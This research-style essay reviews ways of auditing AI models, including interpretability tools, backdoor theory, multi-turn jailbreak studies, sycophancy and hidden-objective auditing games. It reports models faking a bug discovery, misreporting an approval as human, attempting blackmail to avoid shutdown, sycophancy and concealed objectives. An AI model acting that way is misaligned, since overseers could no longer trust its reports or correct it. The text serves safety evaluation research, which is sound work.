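Each d is a fixed pattern of activity called a feature, each f is that feature's current strength, and c is a constant. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises the features' total strength, so most strengths are zero for any given token. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strong and give it a label, such as "flattery" or "tax law". They label features rather than the individual numbers in h because each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, while a feature may correspond to one.

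Feature labels are guesses based on examples. A feature that seems to stand for flattery might really respond to exclamation marks. The approximation is also incomplete, and the part it misses could contain what the tester is looking for. So finding a well-tested feature is informative, but not finding one is only weak evidence that the model lacks what it stands for.

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Probes built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of user message, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result favours ordinary probes when the tester has labelled examples of a known problem. It doesn't show which method is better for finding a problem nobody has thought of.

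### Reading unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced another way of reading activations, the Jacobian lens. They were looking for internal activity that the model could put into words if the occasion arose. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would alter the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

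J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying the current activations by J estimates what they would contribute to the final layer in a typical context. The model's usual last step then converts this estimate into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores rank the words that such activity tends to make the model produce at some point, though not necessarily next. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt.

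In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to find a bug in some code, failed, and decided to insert a fake one and report it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model's text suggested any deception.

A word on the lens's list can still be hard to interpret. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the list included "fake" and "fraud", apparently because the model had recognized the deception. The same words appeared when Opus 4.6 had a second agent approve its action and passed this off as a human's approval. An auditor would need the transcript to tell whether the model had detected a deception or committed one.

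The lens also misses a lot. It returns single tokens, so without an extension it handles multi-word concepts poorly, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the activity the lens picks out holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the model's total activity. When the researchers deleted this activity, which they call the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

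This result suggests which faults the lens might catch in an audit. A plan that requires several steps probably passes through the J-space, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour could occur without appearing there.

Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Anthropic has released code for the method, and Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The example is a useful check that the lens runs on a model other than Anthropic's, but it doesn't test how reliably the lens finds misconduct.

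### Altering the activity

A word on the list might be only a by-product of the model's processing. To find out whether the activity behind the word affects the answer, researchers change that activity and see what happens. They call this steering. They can add a pattern v to the activations h, remove it, or swap it for another. Adding it replaces h with h + sv, where s sets the strength.

Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens returned it partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in four questions about the country, and all four answers changed to match. Several separate processes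 must therefore use the same pattern.

Another swap had only a partial effect. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but continued it in fluent Spanish when asked to go on. So changing what a model can report about its activity doesn't necessarily change what it does.

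Gurnee and colleagues used the same approach on a safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, works as an email assistant and finds out that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. With its activations unchanged, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed the patterns for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". After that, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

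A tester with black-box access would have seen that the model never attempted blackmail here, but would have had no sure way to tell how much this depended on the model recognising the test. The experiment shows that it did so to some extent, but in most of the altered runs the model still refused, often arguing that blackmail is wrong whatever the circumstances.

The 7% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would blackmail people in real use. The runs came from only six versions of one contrived scenario. Taking out words like "fictional" and "experiment" might also disturb other processing, and customers did not use the altered model. Steering can establish that some internal activity contributes to a behaviour, but forecasting how often the behaviour occurs requires tests of the unaltered model.

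Training on internal activity could also make inspection less useful. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the patterns for these words, so in this case the words contributed to the better behaviour. But a developer who trained a model to have reassuring words in its J-space could not treat them as independent evidence of good conduct.

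### Further training

Fine-tuning a model on very few examples may bring out a hidden ability. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If so little training brings back detailed answers, the model probably had the knowledge already and had only learned to withhold it.

The tester has to make sure the new training doesn't teach the ability being tested. Suppose a model gets 30% of a set of chemistry questions right. The tester trains it on 50 full-effort answers about history and law, and its chemistry score rises to 80%. The examples contained no chemistry, so the model was probably underperforming before. If the examples had been about chemistry, the tester would need to give the same training to a model known to lack the knowledge and compare the gains.

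If the score stays at 30%, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have been too short or badly chosen. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to build models that lacked an ability by removing text about biological threats from the training data. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as models that relied on later safety training. An auditor who could read the training data would have had good reason to expect this result, and could use that knowledge to interpret the score.

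### A trigger in one input in 10,000

The theoretical case for inspection begins with a fault that occurs only when the input contains some trigger and gives no sign of itself otherwise. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, the chance that 1,000 random tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

A tester would need about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, develops this into a set of bounds. The tester wants to estimate the average harm in use, but the trigger may be rarer in tests than in use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that is tested in hardly any snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share in use, m the number of tests, and L the increase in average harm per input when the trigger is present,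 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the last column below, ε is 1 in 10,000, δ is 10%, m is 1,000 and L is 1. In the last row, r is the error the tester will accept, η is the chance of exceeding it, and γ is the quality of a probe for the trigger. γ equals the probe's success rate on inputs with the trigger plus its success rate on inputs without it, minus 1.

| Method | Claimed result | Example |
|---|---|---|
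| Random tests | Worst-case average error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m | 2.3 percentage points |
| Adaptive tests | Worst-case average error of at least (εL/4)(1 − mε) | 0.002 percentage points |
| Internal probe | (18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/η) samples are enough | About 62,000 samples for an error of five points, with γ = 0.8 and η = 5% |

The argument about random tests compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless the input contains the trigger. If no test contains the trigger, both models give the same results, so the tester can't know whether the rate of harm in real use is 0% or 10%. This is correct, but it depends more on the tests being unlike real use than on the model being a black box. If the tester could sample inputs from real use, where one in ten contains the trigger, 29 inputs would give a 95% chance of including it at least once.

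For adaptive tests, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random among the possible inputs, so the next input has the same chance of being a trigger whatever the tester has seen so far. Cen and Alur expect an audit to be more likely to detect a violation if the auditor chooses each query based on earlier outputs. That can't help against this construction because, as with the combination lock, failed attempts contain no clues.

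But the bound is tiny. If triggers are scattered at random, they are on average as rare in use as in the tests, so the expected harm is about 0.01%, and a tester who reported no harm would be almost right. Srivastava acknowledges that this is why the bound involves ε instead of the larger δ. Adaptive testers may fail to find a rare trigger, but the result doesn't show that they overlook large risks.

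Srivastava adds cryptography to make the risk large. The trigger becomes a pair of numbers that match according to a secret function, and anyone with a key can produce matching pairs. A tester without the key has practically no chance of guessing one, but when the model is in use, every input could be a trigger. This requires someone who knows the secret to send triggers deliberately, so the argument describes sabotage and hardly applies to a fault that training produced by accident. It also fails if the tester has any way to compute the secret function.

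Srivastava's result for internal probes is weaker evidence for looking inside the model than it looks, because the tester using them has two advantages that the others lack. One is a supply of inputs from real use. A black-box tester with the same inputs could score the outputs directly. By a standard inequality, that tester would need only 738 samples for an error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence, compared with 62,000 for the probe.

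The other advantage is a probe with known error rates. But measuring how often a probe recognises a trigger requires examples of the trigger, which is what the tester was trying to find in the first place. By Srivastava's own account, the random construction is also designed to leave no cluster in the model's activity and no telltale structure in its weights, so both the probe and the conversation might fail to detect the trigger in a model built that way.

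The proof has errors too. Partway through, Srivastava finds that the number of samples first proposed is too small and replaces it. The formula that corrects the harm estimates for the probe's mistakes is also wrong. If the trigger appears in 10% of inputs, and harm occurs always and only when it is present, the true average harm is 10%. With a probe that is right 90% of the time, both on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it, the formula gives about 1.2%, however many samples the tester collects. The formula for how often the trigger occurs is correct, and is the same one used to correct a judge model's count.

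The preprint therefore gives good support for the claim that tests can't rule out a rare fault that gives no warning, but it doesn't establish that inspection can. Srivastava also states that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models contain such triggers.

### Backdoors that resist inspection

A backdoor is a trigger planted on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model, but keeps a key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few digits of the application. It could then sell this service to applicants.

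Their first construction works for any such classifier and uses digital signatures, which a program can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature and, if it isn't, behaves exactly as before. Even someone who can query both the original and the altered version cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a signature-based backdoor can survive further training.

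That guarantee covers only people who can't see the weights, but the second construction also holds against people who have the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method and tampers only with the random numbers that start it off. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody can efficiently tell the result from a clean model, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their proof covers two kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and both are far simpler than modern language models.

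According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a 2024 study extended the theory to some language models, but only by assuming a very powerful form of encryption that hides how a program works.

Attackers who can only corrupt the training data are in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who labels some training examples as triggers and relies on ordinary training to create the backdoor. The backdoor works only if the model can learn from these examples which inputs are triggers, and then a defender who has as many examples and runs the same training can learn to recognize them too.

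Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two kinds of secret key. With the simple key, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. With the key based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The defender still needs labelled examples of the trigger, which might come from red teaming or from an investigation after an attack. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing the rule from discovering that a backdoor exists, and proves nothing about discovery. The result also does not cover backdoors that somebody writes directly into the weights or introduces through the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues do.

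Checking the training instead of the finished model may protect a buyer who distrusts the supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier could prove it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers it did not control. This proof would be a form of outside-the-box evidence. They expect it to be much harder to arrange when the buyer depends on the supplier's expertise as well as its computers.

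### Amodei and Nanda

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made an ambitious case for inspection in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argued that training might produce models that deceive people or seek power, and that developers would struggle to detect this from behaviour alone. He wanted a test, similar to a medical scan, that would find most such problems before release. He thought such a test might be five to ten years away, and feared that extremely powerful AI would arrive sooner. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

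Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that published the results on sparse autoencoders, responded to this kind of hope the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He considered the research worthwhile but doubted that its methods would ever be highly reliable. They make errors that nobody can fully measure, and when they find no deception, they may have missed it. He didn't think behavioural tests would be highly reliable either, so he recommended using several imperfect methods together.

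Combining methods helps more when they fail on different models. If three methods each missed 20% of deceptive models, and did so independently, all three together would miss 0.8%. If all three missed the same models, together they would still miss 20%.

Later evidence favours Nanda's view on reliability. The Jacobian lens reads only part of a model's activity, and the theory of backdoors describes models in which inspection would find nothing. But Nanda also expected that interpretability could strengthen behavioural tests, for instance by suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested. The blackmail experiment suppressed this recognition and exposed behaviour that 180 ordinary runs had not.

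Both men have since kept to their general positions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team said it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on specific safety problems where it could measure progress, and that it would try simple methods first. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still counted interpretability among the main defences against misbehaving AI. He argued that people who understood a model's mechanism could work out what it would do in situations they could not test. That July, Anthropic presented the Jacobian lens as "an imperfect tool" and was optimistic that it could catch problems its monitoring might otherwise miss. This was a much smaller claim than the reliable detection Amodei had hoped for by 2027.

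## Whether static scores predict behaviour in conversation

Inspection cannot yet show how a model will behave, so developers and buyers depend on behavioural tests. Static tests are the easiest of these to repeat and compare. A static score might predict behaviour in conversation closely, so that a model that fails on 3% of single prompts also fails about 3% of the time when users reply. Or it might only rank models correctly, which is enough for a buyer choosing between two. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which someone tries to get a harmful answer, but one large trial followed people who wanted medical advice.

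### Cisco's tests of 15 models

In May 2026 Cisco published results from both kinds of test on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It sent each model 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total. It also made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the usual benchmarks are inadequate.

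| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, attacks in conversation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
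| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The single-prompt rates poorly predicted the rates in conversation. The two differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models, and Cisco recommends reviewing any such model by hand before deploying it.

The single-prompt rates were a better guide to the models' rough order in conversation. The five Claude models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 all had single-prompt rates below 5%, and none exceeded 25% in conversation. Gemini 3 Pro, the two Grok settings and the three Nova models all had single-prompt rates of 18% or more, and five of those six exceeded 28% in conversation. But Gemini 3 Pro had a lower single-prompt rate than Nova 2 Lite, even though attacks in conversation succeeded about nine times as often against Gemini.

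Part of this may come from how the rates were calculated. The single-prompt rate is a share of prompts, while the conversational rate is a share of attacks, which averaged 4.8 per conversation. Nova 2 Lite's 7.89% could therefore mean that attackers succeeded at least once in about 8% of conversations, if the successes were concentrated in a few, or in as many as 38%, if each success came in a different conversation. The higher figure exceeds the model's single-prompt rate. Counting by conversation could therefore erase the apparent improvement of all three Nova models. The increases in the other models would remain if their conversations contained similar numbers of attacks, because the rate by conversation would be at least as high as the rate by attack.

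The design also doesn't show why the rates differ. Each model faced 2,006 prompts but only about 97 conversations, so the two tests cannot have matched requests one for one. Cisco chose many of the prompts because they had worked before, and some were already disguised. A model could do worse in conversation because the requests were harder, the attacker had more messages, the transcript was longer, or the attacker adapted. Cisco calls the analysis "comparative rather than causal".

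Each model faced about 466 attacks on average. If the attacks were independent, the margin of error for GPT-5.4 would be about 4 points. If all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together, there would be only 97 independent results and the margin would be nearly 9 points. GPT-5.4's 22-point increase is too large to be due to chance in either case. Much of the ranking of the eight models with rates between 8% and 16% in conversation is uncertain.

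The two Grok results make a cleaner comparison, because they come from the same model and tests with one setting changed. Turning reasoning on lowered the success rate by 10 points on single prompts and by 45 points in conversation. A company that ran only the single-prompt test would have learned that reasoning helped but greatly underestimated how much.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* describes an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, in which attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single-prompt attacks. In both studies, outsiders must rely on Cisco's labels for which attacks succeeded, since the 2026 report reuses labels from the company's own process without rechecking them. Cisco also tested the models without the filters and instructions that products add. Amy Chang, one of the two researchers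 on the 2026 study, told Help Net Security that such safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it.

### Long conversations with a fixed aim

To learn whether conversation itself makes a model less safe, a tester has to keep the harmful request the same while the conversation gets longer. Salmani and Lewis (2026) did this with three open-weight models in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They used two requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the model under test played a user who kept asking, so both sides were equally capable. Llama Guard 4, a model trained for this task, classified every reply as safe or unsafe.

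In the short version of the experiment, the model under test wrote two alternative replies at each step, and the simulated user wrote two answers to each. This produced a tree with 2,048 branches by the model's sixth reply, and Salmani and Lewis built ten such trees for each model and request. A complete tree soon becomes too large, so for longer conversations they ran 2,500 single-path conversations for each model and request, up to the 51st reply.

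| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These figures are the shares of replies that were safe at a given point, so extra attempts cannot explain the fall. If every reply had the same 10% chance of being unsafe, the share of safe replies would stay at 90%. The fall therefore shows that later replies in these conversations were less safe than earlier ones.

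It doesn't show which feature of the conversations was responsible. As a conversation goes on, the transcript gets longer, the requests accumulate and the model's own earlier concessions become part of its input. Salmani and Lewis found that, as the conversations went on, the judge classified more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the model's replies continued to get worse. Increasingly blatant requests are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, after an unsafe reply, even a harmless-looking message such as "and then?" can be a request for more unsafe content.

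The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, whereas a real attacker would stop once they had the answer. Some of the low figures at the 51st reply must therefore come from conversations in which the model had produced an unsafe reply long before. The early replies matter more for finding out whether a model will produce an unsafe reply at all. Between 67% and 75% of the total fall had occurred by the sixth reply, so a six-turn test would have revealed most of it.

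Two requests are too few to show how common such a decline is, and Salmani and Lewis present the work as a proof of concept. The first-reply scores in the short experiment are each based on only 20 replies, so even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The judge may also have become stricter as the transcripts filled with harmful requests. These limitations are unlikely to explain falls of 39 to 57 points within six replies. All three models had perfect scores at first on the weapons request, so a tester could not have used those scores to predict what followed.

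### Adapting without a longer conversation

A Microsoft Research program, CART (Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming), separates adaptation from length in the opposite way. For text models, each test is a single message, but the results of earlier tests determine what the program tries next. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compares the program with sending prompts from existing benchmarks unchanged.

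A challenger model writes a test, often based on a benchmark prompt, the target model answers and a judge model scores the answer. The program then has to choose the next kind of risk to test. For a kind that has produced f failures in n tests, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and picks the kind with the highest draw. After five failures in ten tests, the draws average 50%. After no failures in ten tests, they average about 8%. For a kind that the program has not yet tried, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The program therefore returns often to known weaknesses but occasionally tries something else. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found nothing, and two-thirds of the remaining 87 went to the two weakest areas.

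Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with cases from three collections. The adaptive tests had a higher failure rate in every comparison with static tests. The difference was largest in the collection of tasks for models that use tools, where the static tests found almost no failures and the adaptive tests found a substantial number in every model.

They examined Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, in most detail. Seven models served as challengers and the same seven as judges, and each pairing was run once, making 49 adaptive runs. Kimi's failure rate in these runs ranged from 8.1% to 77%. When the same seven judges scored its answers to the unchanged prompts, the rate ranged from 0% to 5.5%. Lenient or strict judging therefore cannot explain the difference.

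The comparison shows that a system can have a low score on fixed prompts and still fail on many related ones, even when every conversation lasts only one turn. It is much weaker evidence of how much the adapting contributed, because the challenger also rewrote the prompts and might have found many of the same failures by doing so without seeing any results. Zhang and colleagues suggest a comparison with randomly expanded test sets of the same size, which would settle this.

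The choice of tests also affects the failure rate. Suppose a model fails half the time on one kind of question and never on another. A test divided equally between them gives a failure rate of 25%. A program that discovers the weakness and draws 90% of its questions from the first kind reports 45%, though the model is the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their rates describe what the search found and do not estimate how often the failures occur in use.

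In one collection, drawn from benchmarks of harmful requests, the adaptive program also tested for faults such as needless refusals and the model's false claims about its own identity. Tests for these two faults produced many failures, while tests for explicit jailbreaks produced relatively few. Some of the higher rate therefore comes from failures that the original benchmarks were not designed to measure. For three abilities, Zhang and colleagues could compare the average severity of the results for all seven models. Problems were more severe in the adaptive tests in 13 of the 21 comparisons and less severe in the other eight.

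The experiment with Kimi also shows why an adaptive result is hard to use as a score. The failure rate averaged 57.8% with GPT-5.5 as the challenger, but 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of challenger accounted for 74% of the variation among the 49 runs, and the choice of judge for about 6%. Two auditors running the same program on the same target could report failure rates that differ by a factor of four or more if they chose different challengers.

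### People with a medical question

Most users are not trying to get round a model's restrictions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

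The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and assigned them at random to one of four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. People in the fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a web search or their own knowledge. Each participant read a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

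Given the complete scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models. If a third of responses from the model groups named one, a little under half of the control group's would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. On these measures, access to a model that could give the right answer nearly every time did not help people, and may have made them worse at finding the cause.

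In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases when conversing with participants, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Part of this drop occurred because participants did not pass on facts they had read. Bean and colleagues closely examined 30 conversations, of which 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant later added more in only seven of those.

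The rest of the loss came when participants failed to use a correct suggestion. On average, a model mentioned 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34% were correct. Participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones, since 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

Wording also affected the model's advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A static test that used only one wording might have recorded either answer.

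To see whether a conventional test would have predicted the results, the researchers selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. Their scores on each topic were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions, but fewer than 20% of the participants using it succeeded on the scenario.

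Simulated users predicted the results with real people little better than static scores did. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant. The simulated participants did better than the real ones, their results did not vary as people's did, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. A fully interactive automated test can therefore still give much too favourable a picture of how a model performs with real people. Having a doctor play the patient might also make the results too favourable, because a doctor knows which symptoms to mention.

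The trial's participants acted out a written case, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or less clearly. All three models are now old, and a newer one that asks more questions could recover some of the missing facts. Users with relevant training may also do better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 medical students, those with a model gave the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and those without one 32.4%. The students probably knew better which facts to supply and which suggestions to believe.

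The Oxford Internet Institute, where the study's lead author works, called for tests with a wide range of real users and compared them to clinical trials of medicines. The comparison fits these results well. An exam score can show that a model has the knowledge a patient needs, just as a laboratory test can show that a drug kills a bacterium, but whether patients get better depends on what happens when they use the model or take the drug.

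### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer's own tests can also miss a fault that users notice within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

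OpenAI's pre-release tests did not catch the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company told testers to concentrate on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say. Even so, a small group of expert testers raised concerns. A press article reproduced in ISPR's *Perils of presence* concludes that OpenAI gave more weight to the enthusiasm of a broader group.

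A static test for sycophancy would probably have caught much of the problem, so this case does not prove that static tests miss what conversation finds. Asking the old and new versions for their opinions on a list of bad business plans would have been enough to show that the new one praised more of them. The main defect was that nobody had included such a test.

The episode is better evidence for the value of exploration. People who talked to the model noticed that something was wrong without being told to look for it. But OpenAI had encouraging results as well as a few uneasy testers, and it released the model. If the testers had written even 50 fixed prompts to check for the problem, they could have shown the company how much the behaviour had changed. It would also help to know how often expert testers have doubts about updates that turn out well. If they have doubts about every release,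 their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem.

In its first explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on people's immediate reactions and had made too little allowance for how their use of ChatGPT changes over time. A reply that users like at first can be bad for them if every later reply resembles it. Neither a single-turn test nor a quick rating of one answer would measure this effect.

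In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged more generally that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew longer. For example, a model might correctly refer someone to a suicide helpline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later. Salmani and Lewis measured the same kind of decline, but OpenAI also has access to its own products and their records. The findings OpenAI has described from its newer adaptive audits concern agents carrying out tasks, so they provide little evidence about long personal conversations.

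### What a static score is still good for

A failure on a static test matters even if the model resists persuasion well, because anyone can send the single message that produced the dangerous answer. Nova 2 Lite had a low failure rate in conversation, but a company's users could still get a prohibited answer from it with one in three of the prompts on Cisco's list.

A passing score gives an upper estimate of the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. The experiments with long conversations and with CART show that the actual rate can be far higher once a user persists or rewords the request, so a developer has to test conversations to support a claim about them.

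Static scores remain useful for comparing versions of one model, particularly for checking whether a small change has brought back a known fault. Even then, they can understate the effect of a change. In the Grok results, the benefit of a setting was more than four times as large in conversation as on single prompts, and harm from a change could be underestimated in the same way. Developers can reduce this risk by including some scripted conversations in the fixed test set.

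A knowledge test can also rule a model out. If a model cannot identify a heart attack from a complete description, it is unlikely to do so from a patient's vague one. Medical exams can still be used for this purpose after the Oxford trial, but the trial is a strong reason not to treat a pass as evidence that patients will benefit.

It is still unclear how well static scores rank models for use in conversation. Cisco's results suggest that the scores are loosely related to behaviour in conversation, with large exceptions, some of which may come from how Cisco counted.

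### An experiment to separate the causes

Each of these studies changed more than one thing at once. A better experiment would give each model the same few hundred harmful requests in six ways. One judge, who doesn't know which way was used, would decide whether any reply contained the prohibited information.

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Single | The request, once |
| Repeated | The request ten times, each in a new conversation |
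| Padded | Nine harmless messages, then the request |
| Scripted | Ten messages written beforehand |
| Replayed | Ten messages that an adaptive attacker wrote for a different model |
| Adaptive | Ten messages, each written after the attacker has read the last reply |

Comparing the repeated condition with the single one shows how much an attacker gains from extra attempts. Comparing the padded condition with the single one shows whether length alone weakens the safeguards. The scripted condition shows what a permanent benchmark of conversations could find. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is one such benchmark, with 10,389 conversations of two to six messages, fixed in advance.

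The comparison between the replayed and adaptive conditions matters most for the argument about conversation. The same attacker writes the same number of messages with the same skill in both, but the messages respond to the model under test only in the adaptive condition. If the two conditions produce nearly the same number of failures, testers could keep a library of old attacks and rerun it on every new model with little effort. If the adaptive condition produces many more, testers have to react to each model's replies, however much work that takes.

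About 290 requests per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 30%. Using the same requests in every condition would add precision. To find out whether single-prompt scores rank models correctly, researchers would need many more models than Cisco had. With 15 models and an observed correlation of 0.6 between single-prompt and conversation scores, the true correlation could lie between about 0.13 and 0.85. With 60 models, the range would narrow to about 0.41 to 0.74. These ranges assume that the models are independent, so several versions from one company count for less than the same number from different companies.

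The question about ordinary users needs a separate trial, because the Oxford researchers found that simulated patients are a poor substitute for people. Researchers could record each model's exam score and its results with simulated users, publish their predictions, and then randomly assign people to the models. The Oxford trial collected 2,400 responses but covered only three models. Five times as many responses would be enough to test 60 models with 200 responses each. The margin of error for each model's success rate would be about seven points, wider than in the Oxford trial, but with more models researchers could see much more clearly whether exam scores and results with simulated users predict how well people do.

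## Whether inspection finds what conversation misses

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model usually can't tell whether the model is sound or the audit missed something. To avoid this problem, researchers plant a fault on purpose. One team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way and, often, to deny it. Other people then investigate the model without being told what the fault is. Some can only send it messages, while others can also examine its internals. The first team knows the fault, so it can check each report and see how much the extra access helped. Researchers call this an auditing game, and they call the altered model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease.

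If every model in the game has a fault, an investigator who suspects every model is always right. The organisers have to include some harmless models to measure false alarms.

### The hidden-objective audit

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a game of this kind in March 2025. The planted objective was reward-model sycophancy. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and a language model with this objective aims for a high score even when another answer would serve the user better. They also trained the model to conceal the objective. Three of the four teams of investigators found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

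Internal analysis was partly responsible for the teams' success. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how the teams identified the objective by looking at which sparse autoencoder features were active, but adds that this was one of several techniques in the audit. Two others were behavioural. The tester either has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or removes the chat format and gives the model plain text to continue. Both techniques can bring out information that a model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant, and neither requires inspecting its internals. The three successes in four therefore reflect a mixture of methods, and four teams are too few to estimate how much any one method contributed.

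### AuditBench

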